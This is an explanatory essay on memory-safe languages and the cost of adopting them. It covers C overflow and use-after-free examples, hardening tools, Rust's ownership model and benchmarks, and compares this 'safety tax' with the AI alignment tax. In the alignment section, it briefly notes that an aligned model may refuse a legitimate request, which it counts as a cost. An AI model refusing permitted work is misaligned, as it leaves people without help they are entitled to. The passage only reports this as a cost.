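# Memory-Safe Programming Languages and the Price of Safety: What Their Adoption Suggests about the Cost of AI Alignment

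## Memory bugs and the idea of a safety tax

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use, and only while it is entitled to use it. Some programming languages, including Java, Python, Go, Swift and Rust, enforce this by default, either through the compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run) or through support software that runs alongside the program. C and C++ do not, and most of the world's operating systems, web browsers and network software are written in them.

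Engineers have known about the dangers of memory-unsafe code for more than half a century, according to *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, Bob Lord's post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which blames such code for a major internet outage in 1988. For most of that time the industry kept using memory-unsafe languages, largely because the safe alternatives made programs slower or required work that nobody wanted to pay for. More recently, much of the industry has changed course. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the developers of the Linux kernel have all adopted Rust, a memory-safe language that reached version 1.0 in 2015. People disagree about why the change came when it did. The answer matters to people who worry about AI because they also want an industry to adopt a safer but more expensive version of a technology.

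### Two bugs in a few lines of C

A running program keeps its data in memory, which can be pictured as a very long row of numbered cells, each big enough for one letter. The program takes a stretch of cells, uses it, and gives it back. A pointer is a stored cell number that marks where a stretch begins. Nothing in the cells shows where the stretch ends or whether it is still in use, so in C the programmer has to keep track of both.

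Suppose a program stores each user's name right beside a note of whether the user is an administrator:

```c
struct account {
    char name[8];     /* eight cells for the name */
    int  is_admin;    /* 0 means an ordinary user */
};

void set_name(struct account *a, char *input) {
    strcpy(a->name, input);   /* copies until the input ends */
}
```

`strcpy` copies letters until the input runs out, whatever the size of the destination. If a visitor types a name nine letters long, the ninth letter lands in `is_admin`, which is an out-of-bounds write. The value there is no longer 0, so from then on the program treats the visitor as an administrator, even though they gave no password.

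Writing past the end of a block of memory can let an attacker take control of a program. When one part of a program calls another, the machine stores the address at which to resume afterwards, often near the data that the called part is working on. A long enough overrun replaces that address with one the attacker has chosen, and the machine then jumps there. *CWE-787 Detail* (2009), CVE Find's copy of the standard catalogue entry for out-of-bounds writes, lists changed return addresses as a way for an adversary to run unauthorised code. Reading past the end can also do serious harm. Heartbleed, a flaw of this kind that researchers discovered in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, led to the theft of millions of hospital patient records, according to the US government report that Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025) describes.

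A bounds check prevents both by testing, while the program runs, whether an index lies inside the array it refers to. Here, the program would compare the length of the input with eight before copying anything.

The other common bug has to do with time rather than space.

```c
struct session *s = malloc(sizeof *s);  /* take a block of memory */
s->on_close = say_goodbye;              /* address of code to run later */
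free(s);                                /* give the block back */

char *msg = malloc(sizeof *s);          /* may be the same block again */
receive(msg, sizeof *s);                /* attacker's bytes fill it */

s->on_close();                          /* runs whatever is there now */
```

The program has freed the block but kept the pointer `s`. Memory managers reuse freed blocks, so the next request may well get the same memory, and this time an incoming message fills it. The last line then reads an address from that memory and runs the code at that address, which was chosen by whoever wrote the message. Engineers call this a use-after-free. A bounds check doesn't prevent it, because the old pointer still leads to valid memory, even though that memory is now being used for something else.

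In real programs the `free` and the later use can sit in different files, which makes the mistake harder to see than in a six-line example. *CWE-416*, the use-after-free entry in the catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, gives a more realistic case: one branch of a program frees a block when an error occurs, and a later branch passes the same pointer to a logging function to report the error. MITRE adds that another error has usually come first, such as a race between two threads or confusion over which part of the code is responsible for freeing the memory. Skill reduces memory bugs but does not eliminate them. Matt Miller (2020), one of Microsoft's leading specialists in this kind of flaw, included in his slides a memory bug that he had introduced into the Windows kernel himself in 2016.

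Most safe languages prevent use-after-free with a garbage collector, a component that runs alongside the program and recycles only the blocks of memory that nothing refers to any longer. Microsoft (2019) explained that the collector's overhead is usually too high for operating system kernels and networking software. The languages that suit such software have therefore usually not been memory-safe, which left the code with the most power over a machine with the least protection.

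### How much of the problem is memory

Three counts of memory bugs appear in nearly every argument on the subject, and the oldest is Microsoft's. The company's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that about 70% of the flaws to which it assigns a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number each year are memory safety issues. A CVE number is a public identifier that a product's maker typically assigns when someone finds a flaw. *Software Memory Safety* (2023), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, gives the period behind the figure as 2006 to 2018. The share stayed about the same despite training, code review and many bug-finding tools.

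Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, found a similar share in its own code. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that around 70% of serious security bugs were memory safety problems, based on 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015. Half of the memory bugs were use-after-frees. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates the finding to 2020.

The last count concerns flaws that attackers used. Project Zero, a Google security team, keeps a record of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker can fix them. Maddie Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, found that 39 of that year's 58 zero-days, or 67%, were memory corruption bugs, 17 of them use-after-frees. In Chromium, 13 of 14 were memory corruption bugs. Stone considered only two of the 58 novel, so attackers did not need to be inventive.

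Microsoft counted every flaw with an identifier, Chromium only the severe ones, and Project Zero, as Stone notes, only those that somebody caught in use and made public. The close agreement among such different samples is good evidence that memory bugs dominated in large bodies of C and C++. But the share of bugs that are memory bugs doesn't show whether the total is falling. If a company halves both its memory bugs and its other bugs, the share stays at 70%, though its customers are a good deal safer. Something like this seems to have happened at Microsoft, where Miller reported that most vulnerabilities were not known to have been exploited and that exploiting them had become more expensive.

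They are also historical shares, for particular products up to 2018, around 2020 and in 2021. Android's share has fallen a long way since, so 70% can't be assumed to hold for software today. But the bugs persist. MITRE kept use-after-free on its 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and an October 2026 entry in the GCVE vulnerability database describes one in Chrome's JavaScript engine that could let a malicious web page run an attacker's code inside the browser's sandbox, the walled-off process that limits what such code can reach.

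### What safety costs, and who pays

CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of flaw. Adopting them still carries a safety tax, which is the extra cost of the safe version of a technology compared with the unsafe version. For memory safety, this tax has three parts.

The speed cost is slower execution or extra memory use when the program runs. The NSA says it comes mainly from garbage collection and from checking bounds on array accesses, and calls the overhead of the checks considerable. The writing cost is the time developers spend writing, reviewing and maintaining the code. The NSA warns that some languages are so strict that it can take considerable work just to get a program to compile. The migration cost is what it takes to move existing code, tools and people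 to the new language. Programmers have to learn the language and make beginners' mistakes in it, while newcomers who already know it have to learn the old code. There is often a great deal of old code. According to Android's *Memory safety*, languages such as C and C++ account for over 70% of the code in Google's mobile operating system, and rewriting all of it in Rust is not feasible.

These burdens fall on different people. Users wait longer every time they run the program, and developers do extra work with every change. Migration is a one-time burden, and only for those who already own a lot of unsafe code, so the same language can impose a small safety tax on a new company and an enormous one on an old company.

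Developers can also reduce one part of the safety tax by accepting more of another. Chromium's developers set out two broad options. They could restrict C++ itself, with bounds checks, garbage collection and perhaps a ban on ordinary pointers, and accept some loss of speed. Or they could adopt a language that does most of its checking at compile time, which would lose less speed but require them to connect the new language to millions of lines of C++.

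The safety tax is the cost of the safe version minus the cost of the unsafe one, and the unsafe version has costs of its own. The NSA notes that C programs slow down by a similar amount when programmers add bounds checks by hand. Hard-to-diagnose crashes and urgent patches also take up developers' time. To contain memory bugs, Chrome runs risky code in separate processes, which use a lot of resources, especially on phones. Chromium's rules forbid code from handling untrustworthy input, using an unsafe language and running with high privilege all at once. Developers had to hold back some features because a new process would have used too many resources. With such costs included, the tax could in principle be negative, but whether it ever has been would have to be measured.

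### The same idea in AI

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it is reliably trying to do what the people responsible for it want. The alignment tax is the AI version of the safety tax, the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system loses nothing, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment takes away all of the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the truth probably lies somewhere in between.

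In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

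Leike also proposed a way to express the performance tax in money, based on how much extra computation the aligned model needs, when in use, to match the unaligned model's performance. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but by the reasoning of the first case it should be 30%, because the model would have had to produce one of the four answers anyway.

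The two lists match only in part. The performance tax, which Leike converts into extra computation, closely resembles the speed cost. But a program with bounds checks gives the same answers a little later, whereas an aligned model may give a worse answer or refuse a legitimate request, and extra computation will not always make up for a refusal. The development tax resembles the writing cost in that both consist largely of skilled people's time. However, the writing cost recurs with each new piece of code, while Leike thought most of the development cost did not depend on the size of the model, so it could be a smaller share of a bigger model's total cost.

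In the memory safety list, delay is part of the writing cost. Leike had reason to list it separately, because aligning a model involved a sequence of steps, each waiting on the one before, and more staff would not necessarily shorten it. Leike's list has nothing that corresponds to migrating thirty years of old code. The closest thing is his warning that at some point more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques. That cost would recur with new models, while the migration cost comes from old programs, and this difference may be more important than the one over delay.

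Leike worried mainly about competition. Customers can switch easily between AI models, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the long run. Companies in a fiercely competitive market cannot accept significant taxes unless somebody enforces a standard on all of them. But he thought a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and don't have to compete in a market.

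The phrase "alignment tax" goes back to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, posted as *AI alignment landscape*, in which he credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes Christiano's definition: "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He saw two ways to respond, which were to get people to pay the tax or to reduce it. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the first can mean persuading individual developers to pay, or helping groups coordinate so that they all pay together. The second can mean improving the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align until they compete with the rest, or finding ways to align the algorithms that people already use.

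The distinction applies easily to programming languages. Making a safe language as fast as C reduces the tax by improving the safe alternative, and hardening (making existing C or C++ harder to exploit without changing language) reduces it by improving what people already have. A government rule, or a large customer who insists on safe code, gets people to pay the tax. Each response can encourage the other, since a company that has to pay a tax has a reason to look for ways to lower it, and it is easier to demand that people pay a lower tax. So it won't always be obvious from the record which response led to safer code.

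Lord's post for CISA fits both explanations. He asks in what other industry the market would tolerate such well-understood dangers for decades, which suggests that someone should have made software companies address them. He also says that until a few years ago no language combined C's speed with built-in memory safety, which suggests that companies were waiting for one that did.

People give four accounts of what happened. The traditional one is that safety made programs slower, and that programmers who chose C for demanding work were making a reasonable tradeoff. Admirers of Rust reply that better language design removed most of the slowdown, and that programmers adopted safe languages once they were no longer slow. Many in government security agencies think better design alone would never have been enough, because software makers did not bear the harm their bugs did to customers, so governments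 and buyers had to push them. Defenders of C and C++ doubt that anyone needs to switch, and argue that checks, tools and hardware protection can make those languages safe enough.

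## The view that safety had to be paid for in speed

Until about 2015, programmers had good reason to believe the traditional view that memory safety required giving up speed. The way computers work made safety checks look slow, and researchers who tried to make C safe kept measuring slowdowns that few companies would accept.

### Why C has no bounds checks

When a C program reads element `i` of an array of four-byte numbers, the machine multiplies `i` by four, adds the array's starting address and loads whatever is there. Many processors do this in one instruction. A checked read also has to find the array's length, compare `i` with it and jump to an error routine if `i` is too big. In a loop over a million numbers, that can mean a million comparisons, and `i` is nearly always within bounds.

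Storing an array's bounds may slow a program more than comparing against them. A check requires the array's length, but a C pointer holds only an address. One remedy is a "fat" pointer, which also carries the start and end of the array. On a 64-bit machine an ordinary pointer takes eight bytes and a fat one takes 24. In a list where each item holds an eight-byte number and a pointer to the next item, fat pointers increase the size of each item from 16 bytes to 32. Half as many items then fit in the processor's cache (its small, fast memory), so the program spends more time waiting for main memory, even if every access is within bounds.

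The same concern for efficiency shapes how people write C. In *Cyclone*, a paper on a safe dialect of C, Jim, Morrisett and colleagues (2002) pointed out that C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording its length. This lets a program reuse one buffer for texts of many lengths, but it always risks overwriting the zero. The standard way to step through an array ends with a pointer just past its last element, so out-of-bounds pointers are common. They concluded that C "encourages programming at the edge of safety" and that no amount of programmer training would eliminate the errors.

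In return, programmers got speed. Nagarakatte, Zhao and colleagues (2009), in *SoftBound*, called C "the gold standard for performance" and noted that even the run-time systems of other languages were generally written in C or C++. A slowdown in that layer slows everything built on it, so systems programmers worried about small losses of speed that an application programmer might ignore.

### What garbage collection costs

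Before Rust, preventing use-after-free usually meant using a garbage collector. A typical collector starts from the variables the program is using, follows their pointers to blocks of memory, then follows the pointers in those blocks, and so on. The program can't reach the remaining blocks, so the collector recycles them. Programmers no longer free memory themselves, so they cannot free it too early.

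Following these pointers, or tracing, takes time roughly proportional to the amount of live data, meaning data still in use. If a program has 100 megabytes of live data and 200 megabytes of total memory, it can allocate another 100 megabytes before the collector has to trace the 100 that are live. That is one megabyte of tracing for each megabyte allocated. With live data L and total memory H, the ratio is L/(H − L), so it falls to a half with 300 megabytes of memory and rises to four with 125. A collector can therefore take little time if the program has far more memory than it needs, but a small device may not have that much.

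The simplest collectors also stop the program while they trace, because otherwise it could move pointers around. A game that draws 60 frames a second has about 17 milliseconds for each, so a 50-millisecond pause makes it miss about three frames. In an operating system kernel, the same pause could delay every program on the machine. More elaborate collectors do most of their tracing while the program runs, but this requires the program to do extra bookkeeping.

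Jim and colleagues offered a garbage collector as an option in Cyclone, but said it meant an "unacceptable loss of control" in many cases. They found its effect on speed hard to isolate. It seemed to account for about half the slowdown in one compute-heavy program, and it barely slowed programs that allocated little memory.

### Four attempts to make C safe

Cyclone kept C's syntax and made the compiler responsible for safety. The compiler proved what it could, inserted checks where it couldn't, and rejected some programs outright. Jim and colleagues tested it by porting 12 C programs, about 18,600 lines, and changed about 8% of the lines. The web server and most of the other network programs ran within a few per cent of C's speed, since they spent most of their time waiting for input and output. Programs that mostly computed slowed down much more, and the slowest took 2.85 times as long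 as its C version. Turning off its bounds checks only reduced that to 2.49, so the checks caused the smaller part of the slowdown. Fat pointers and garbage collection probably account for much of the rest.

*CCured* (Necula, McPeak and Weimer, 2002) analysed existing C code to work out how the program used each pointer, then added only the checks that use required. A pointer that never moves through an array needs little more than a check that it isn't null, while one that does needs a bounds check. Only pointers that the program converts between incompatible types need full tracking. The researchers tested it on four programs from SPEC, a standard suite of compute-heavy benchmarks, and on nine small programs from a suite called Olden. In 12 of the 13, at least 80% of pointers were of the kind that needs the least checking. Programs ran 6 to 20 times slower when every pointer was tracked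 in full, but only 0 to about 150% slower when checks were matched to use. Even so, three of the four SPEC programs took about twice as long as the original C. CCured also ignored C's instructions to free memory and used a garbage collector instead.

SoftBound was meant to work on C programs without any changes to their source code. It kept the limits of each pointer in a separate table, so the layout of the program's own data in memory didn't change. On 23 SPEC and Olden programs, Nagarakatte and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 67% and 64% more memory use. Checking only writes cut the slowdown to 22%, and they argued that this would stop nearly all attacks, because attackers typically need at least one out-of-bounds write. However, Heartbleed, five years later, could be exploited with only an out-of-bounds read. SoftBound did not catch use-after-free errors, and adding CETS, a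 companion tool that did, raised the average slowdown to 116%.

One of their results suggests why such figures don't carry over well to other processors. The program `lbm` executed 82% more instructions under SoftBound but took only 3% longer, because the processor had idle capacity while it waited for memory. Nagarakatte and colleagues expected the checks to slow programs more on the simpler processors in phones and embedded devices.

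Engineers at Google built the fourth tool, which is meant for testing. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes a compiler add-on that keeps one "shadow" byte for every eight bytes of a program's memory, recording whether the program may access them. The add-on puts forbidden zones around each block of memory, delays the reuse of freed blocks, and checks the shadow byte before almost every access. On the C and C++ programs in SPEC's 2006 benchmark suite, the average slowdown was 73%, or 26% if the tool checked only writes, and memory use rose to 3.4 times the original.

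That slowdown was well worth accepting for finding bugs before release. In ten months of tests on Chromium, the tool found more than 300 previously unknown bugs, 210 of them uses of freed memory. It would protect less well against an attacker, since an access that jumps far enough past the end of a block can land in another valid block and go undetected. The tool hasn't become much faster either. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the current documentation from the compiler project that distributes the tool, still gives a typical slowdown of 2x.

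### Ten per cent, and what spread instead

*SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, found that defences with an overhead above roughly 10% rarely gained wide adoption. Some people in the field put the limit at 5%, a figure that also appeared in the rules of a Microsoft prize for new defences.

Their comparison suggests that even a 5% slowdown was too much for wide adoption. The four kinds of defence they listed as widely used all had an average slowdown of about zero. Among those not in wide use, the one with the smallest slowdown kept a second copy of each return address to compare with the original. It slowed programs by 5% on average, without protecting the copy from attackers.

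It is harder to show that slowness was the reason. Many of the rejected defences also failed to work with existing libraries, and Szekeres and colleagues blamed this, rather than slowness, for the failure of two that slowed programs fairly little. Their speed figures also came from each tool's developers, who had used different machines and test programs. The clearest evidence that speed mattered comes from address randomisation on Linux. Most distributions randomised the position of libraries, which barely slowed programs, but left the main program at a fixed address, because moving it too would have slowed programs by about 10% on 32-bit machines.

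Address randomisation makes a bug harder to exploit without removing it. An attacker who has overwritten a return address still needs to know where to send the program, and randomisation puts code and data in a different place each time. The protection fails if the attacker can first get the program to reveal an address, which is easier in web browsers because they run scripts supplied by the sites people visit. Szekeres and colleagues listed six attacks from 2011 and 2012 that got past randomisation in this way.

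A stack canary is a secret random value that the compiler places between a function's local data and its return address. An overrun has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address, and the program checks the canary just before the function returns. This slows programs by less than 1% and causes no compatibility problems, but it protects very little. In the earlier example, where the ninth letter of a name turned a visitor into an administrator, the overrun never reaches the canary. An attacker who can choose which array element to write to can also skip over the canary.

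Low-overhead partial defences were also attractive because a compiler or operating system maker could turn them on without asking application programmers to do anything. Full memory safety for C has stayed rare. *Compiler-Based Memory Safety Instrumentations in Practice* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed many tools to catch out-of-bounds accesses but that only a few are in use. Narrower protection now slows programs less than it used to. *ShadowBound* (2024), which protects only the heap (the memory a program requests as it runs), slowed SPEC's 2017 suite by 5.72% and its 2006 suite by 10.58%, so whether it passes the 10% test depends on the benchmark.

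### Customers who refused the faster option

Programmers did not always assume that people would choose speed over safety. In the early 1960s Tony Hoare led the design of an ALGOL 60 compiler at the British computer maker Elliott Brothers. He recalled in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980), that every program it compiled checked each array index against both ends of the array every time the index was used. Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn off the checks in finished programs to make them faster. They unanimously said no, because they already knew how often such errors occurred in real use and that missing one could be disastrous.

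In 1980, Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still hadn't learned the lesson. He said that in any respectable branch of engineering, failure to take such elementary precautions "would have long been against the law".

His customers had more reason than most to want the checks removed, because their machines were slow and the checking instructions took up scarce memory. They also cared about speed. The company had to abandon a later version of the compiler because it read only two characters of a program per second, compared with about a thousand for the old one.

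The story is one man's recollection, though, and Hoare doesn't say how many customers the company asked. The customers were also unusual in two ways that may explain their answer. They had always run with the checks on, so they had seen how many errors the checks caught, whereas a C programmer whose program reads the wrong memory without crashing may never find out. They also ran their own programs, so they would have suffered from the mistakes themselves, unlike a company that sells its software to others.

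### What a slowdown means for 100,000 servers

Suppose a company runs 100,000 servers, all kept busy by the same program, and each costs $5,000 a year to buy, house and power. If the program takes 10% longer, the company needs 110,000 servers to do the same work. The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the slowdowns above.

| Slowdown | Where the figure comes from | Extra servers | Extra cost per year |
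|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Upper estimate for stack canaries | 1,000 | $5 million |
| 10% | Rough adoption limit | 10,000 | $50 million |
| 67% | SoftBound | 67,000 | $335 million |
| 116% | SoftBound with CETS | 116,000 | $580 million |

$50 million would pay for 200 engineers at $250,000 each. A manager could reasonably decide that 200 people looking for bugs would do more good than a defence that slowed programs by 10%, particularly if it gave only partial protection. A 1% slowdown would cost only as much as 20 engineers, who could hardly match a check that runs in every program every time. So it made sense for defences with small slowdowns to spread and those with large ones to stall, at least for a company that counted only its own costs.

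But the sum depends on the company having a huge fleet that spends all its time running the checked code. If that code takes up only a fifth of the servers' time, slowing it by 10% means the company needs 2% more servers, or 2,000. A firm with 20 servers that ran only checked code would need two more, at $10,000 a year. Nobody will notice if a command that took 50 milliseconds now takes 55.

The presumption against safe languages was therefore rational for some software, such as kernels, the parts of a browser that run scripts, games with a deadline for each frame, and heavy numerical work on large fleets of machines. But much other software was also written in C, including tools that mainly wait for a disk, a network or a person. For those programs the speed argument was mostly habit, though there may have been other reasons to keep them in C, such as the work of rewriting them.

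Some of the programs tested ran almost as fast in Cyclone as in C. The small web server `mini_httpd`, for example, took 2.05 seconds in C and 2.09 in Cyclone, a difference of 2%. Jim and colleagues also found an out-of-bounds access in the server code that was meant to stop visitors from reading the password file.

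## The view that better language design removed the cost

People who share Lord's view that no safe language used to match C's speed think Rust now does, including in the compute-heavy programs where Cyclone was slower. Seidel and Beier (2024) explain in *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Systems in Space* that Rust's ownership rules add "zero runtime overhead" because the compiler enforces them before the program runs. On this view, speed was no longer much of a reason to choose C once Rust existed.

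The claim is close to true for use-after-free. It is weaker for out-of-bounds accesses, because Rust still catches many of them with run-time checks.

### Freeing memory without a collector

The Rust Project's textbook gives three rules of ownership. Each value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. A variable's scope is the part of the code where it exists, usually from its declaration to the end of the surrounding block in curly brackets.

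Here is the earlier use-after-free example, rewritten in Rust:

```rust
let s = Box::new(Session { on_close: say_goodbye });  // s owns the block
drop(s);                  // takes ownership of the block and frees it
let msg = receive();      // may get the same memory
(s.on_close)();           // compile error: s no longer owns anything
```

`Box::new` puts the session in a block of memory and makes `s` its owner. `drop` takes ownership and frees the block. Since a value has only one owner, `s` now owns nothing, and the compiler rejects any program that uses it again. In C, the same four steps compile without an error.

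This check adds no code to the finished program. The compiler inserts the instruction to free a block at the point where its owner goes out of scope, which is roughly where a careful C programmer would put it. The program therefore needs no garbage collector and avoids its overhead.

Programs would be very awkward to write if only the owner could look at a value, so Rust also allows borrowing. Code borrows a value by taking a reference to it, which is a pointer that the compiler keeps track of. At any moment a value can have any number of references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but not both. The reason for this rule is easiest to see with a list that grows, as in an example from the Rust Project's *Ownership and Lifetimes*:

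```rust
let mut scores = vec![70, 85, 90];
let first = &scores[0];   // borrows the first number
scores.push(60);          // compile error: first is still in use
println!("{first}");
```

The list has room for three numbers. To add a fourth, the program may have to find a bigger block of memory, copy the numbers into it and free the old block, which would leave `first` pointing at freed memory. Checking scopes alone wouldn't catch this, because `scores` exists the whole time. The borrowing rule catches it, because `push` needs to change the list while `first` still refers to it.

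The compiler also has to follow references from one function to another. For this it uses lifetimes, which are the stretches of a program over which references must stay valid. Mostly it works them out for itself, but sometimes the programmer has to state them:

```rust
fn longer<'a>(x: &'a str, y: &'a str) -> &'a str
```

This function returns the longer of two pieces of text. The label `'a` means the caller can use the result only while both inputs still exist. The compiler can then check every call against this one line, without analyzing the code inside the function.

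A C compiler can plausibly catch the simplest mistakes, such as a function that returns the address of its own temporary data. But as the Rust Project explains, it can't track pointers through several functions, so it has to assume the program is correct. CCured tried to solve this problem by inferring from existing C code how each pointer was used. Rust's designers asked programmers to write that information down, which is the main reason Rust doesn't need a garbage collector.

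The drawback is that the Rust compiler rejects some programs that would have run correctly. Brown University's *Validating References with Lifetimes* gives an example in which a function like `longer` compares two texts, the shorter of which is soon removed from memory. The function would return the text that remains, but its signature allows it to return either one, so the compiler rejects the program. Some common data structures also don't fit the rule that each value has a single owner. In a doubly linked list, each item has pointers from the items before and after it, and neither can be its sole owner.

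Rust programmers usually build such structures with types that count references and enforce the borrowing rule while the program runs, so some run-time overhead returns. Davis, Pai and Palit measured this overhead in *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026), using a skip list, a linked structure that databases use for fast searching. The version with run-time counting took 11% to 17% longer than one with unchecked pointers, because it updated a count and tested a flag on every item it visited. Both versions were still faster than the C program.

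### Bounds checks, and how to get rid of them

The compiler often can't determine an index in advance, because it may depend on what a user types, so Rust does a bounds check while the program runs. If the index is too big, the program panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way instead of accessing the wrong memory.

Rust avoids much of the memory overhead that stored bounds added to the fat pointers of earlier systems. A growable list stores its length, but a reference to a single value needs no length and takes up only eight bytes. Linked structures therefore don't double in size as they did in the earlier example.

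The checks themselves often take little time too. Modern processors predict which way a test will go and keep working without waiting for the result. Since a bounds check almost always passes, the prediction is almost always right. In Davis and colleagues' tests, quicksort in Rust executed 63% more conditional jumps than in C, but the processor mispredicted about as often as with C, and the program took only 2% longer on an AMD machine and 7% longer on an Intel one.

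Programmers can also write loops that need no check:

```rust
for i in 0..n { total += prices[i]; }   // may need a check on every pass
for p in &prices { total += p; }        // no index, so nothing to check
```

The second loop uses an iterator, which produces the items one by one. Any loop has to test whether it has reached the end, and here that test is enough to keep it inside the list. The compiler can often remove the checks from the first loop as well, if it can prove that `n` is at most the length of the list.

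When the compiler can't prove that an index is in bounds, the check it leaves in may slow the program mainly by blocking other optimizations. The programmer who writes the blog kornel.ski notes that a leftover check can stop the compiler from using instructions that process several items at once. Davis and colleagues found something similar in selection sort, which repeatedly scans an array for its smallest remaining number and keeps track of the position of the smallest so far. The scan has already visited that position, so it can't be out of bounds, but the compiler failed to detect this and kept the check. The check prevented it from handling four items per pass as it did for C. On the AMD machine, the Rust program took almost three times as long as the C one.

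A Rust program can't just check the whole range before a loop and stop if the check fails, because it has to panic at the exact access that goes wrong, after doing all the work before it. Davis and colleagues wrote an extra compiler step that makes two copies of the loop. If a test at the start shows that every index will be in range, the program runs the copy without checks, and otherwise it runs the original. With this step, selection sort ran as fast as in C, and a version of merge sort went from 43% slower than C to 9% faster. Matrix multiplication didn't speed up, because the program stored the matrix as a list of rows and each row could have had a different length.

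### Unsafe code behind safe interfaces

Some things that programs need to do are impossible to square with the ownership rules. A driver has to write to hardware at fixed addresses, for example, and a Rust program that calls a C library can't rely on the compiler to check the C. For such cases Rust has unsafe code, which is a marked block where the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee some of the safety rules. Programmers usually wrap it in a function that nobody can misuse:

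```rust
fn last(items: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    if items.is_empty() { return None; }
    // There is at least one item, so this index is in range.
    Some(unsafe { *items.get_unchecked(items.len() - 1) })
}
```

`get_unchecked` reads from the list without a bounds check, so a bad index could make it read out of bounds. The function calling it tests for an empty list first, so no caller of that function can cause this. Anyone reviewing the program for memory errors can concentrate on the unsafe blocks and the code they rely on, whereas in C the error could be anywhere in the program.

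This works only if the people who write the wrappers get them right, and most programs depend on wrappers written by strangers. *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the 500 most widely used Rust packages, which found that more than half call unsafe code, even without counting the standard library. The paper also points out that a caller can't tell whether a safe function contains unsafe code without reading its source.

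Operating systems need a lot of unsafe code. In *An Empirical Study of Rust-for-Linux*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found unsafe code in every major Rust driver for the Linux kernel that they examined, and thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to remove completely. One interface for setting up memory stayed unsafe for more than two years while developers argued over how to fix it.

Mistakes in unsafe Rust can be as serious as mistakes in C. The Hacker News (2025) describes a buffer overflow that Google found in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust image decoder. An attacker might have used it to run code on someone's device. Google fixed it before it reached a public release, and Android's memory allocator, which Google designed to resist this kind of attack, would have made it unexploitable anyway.

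### What the guarantee does not cover

Tiffany and colleagues describe Rust's only promise as the absence of undefined behaviour, meaning errors after which the language no longer specifies what a program will do. The promise covers memory errors and data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordinating and at least one changes it, but not ordinary logic mistakes. Li and colleagues give the example of binder, a Linux driver whose C version had a use-after-free. In the Rust version, the same underlying mistake put memory in the wrong place, and the program still passed all the compiler's checks.

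A much more visible case came on 18 November 2025, when a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, stopped large parts of the web from working for several hours. Cloudflare (2025) explained that part of its software reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to distinguish bots from people. To save time, the software sets aside memory for 200 features in advance, though it normally uses about 60. That morning, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, and the file grew past the 200-feature limit.

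Cloudflare's new traffic-handling program, written in Rust, checked the limit and produced an error. But the programmer had handled the result with `unwrap()`, which takes the value if there is one and panics if there is an error. The program panicked, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

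No memory error was involved. Cloudflare's older program didn't show customers error pages, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away real people. It is not obvious which failure is worse. A panic is much better than letting an attacker take control, but it can still make a website unreachable, and an attacker who finds an input that triggers a panic can use it to knock a service offline.

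### How fast Rust is

In *Towards Understanding the Runtime Performance of Rust*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made one of the first controlled comparisons of Rust with C. They took 22 classic algorithms, such as sorting and searching, from a public library with versions in both languages, and checked by hand that each pair had the same structure. They added ten small programs from a website where people compete to write the fastest solution to a task. Rust was slower on every program and took 77% longer on average. That is about the same as SoftBound's average slowdown, though the test programs were different.

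The result looks less damning in detail, because the researchers had switched on checks for integer overflow, where a number grows too big for its storage. Rust leaves these checks out of finished programs by default. Switching them off reduced the slowdown on the 22 algorithms from 96% to 77%. Also removing the bounds checks, the largest single cause, reduced it to 27%. Much of the remainder came from other safety rules, such as Rust's ban on picking out a letter in a text by its position.

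Zhang and colleagues reasonably required the programs to have matching structures, so that they would compare languages rather than programmers. But this meant testing Rust written in the style of C, with indexes everywhere, which needs the most bounds checks. On the ten competition programs, which people had written to run as fast as possible, the slowdown was 35%. That figure understates the slowdown from safety checks, because many of those Rust programs used unsafe code to skip them.

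Davis and colleagues tested 12 programs in 2026, including four based on real applications and libraries, and wrote some of them in several ways. The table shows the change in running time from C to Rust for some of these.

| Program | AMD machine | Intel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | +193% | +57% |
| Matrix multiplication, using indexes | +86% | +71% |
| Matrix multiplication, using iterators | −5% | +1% |
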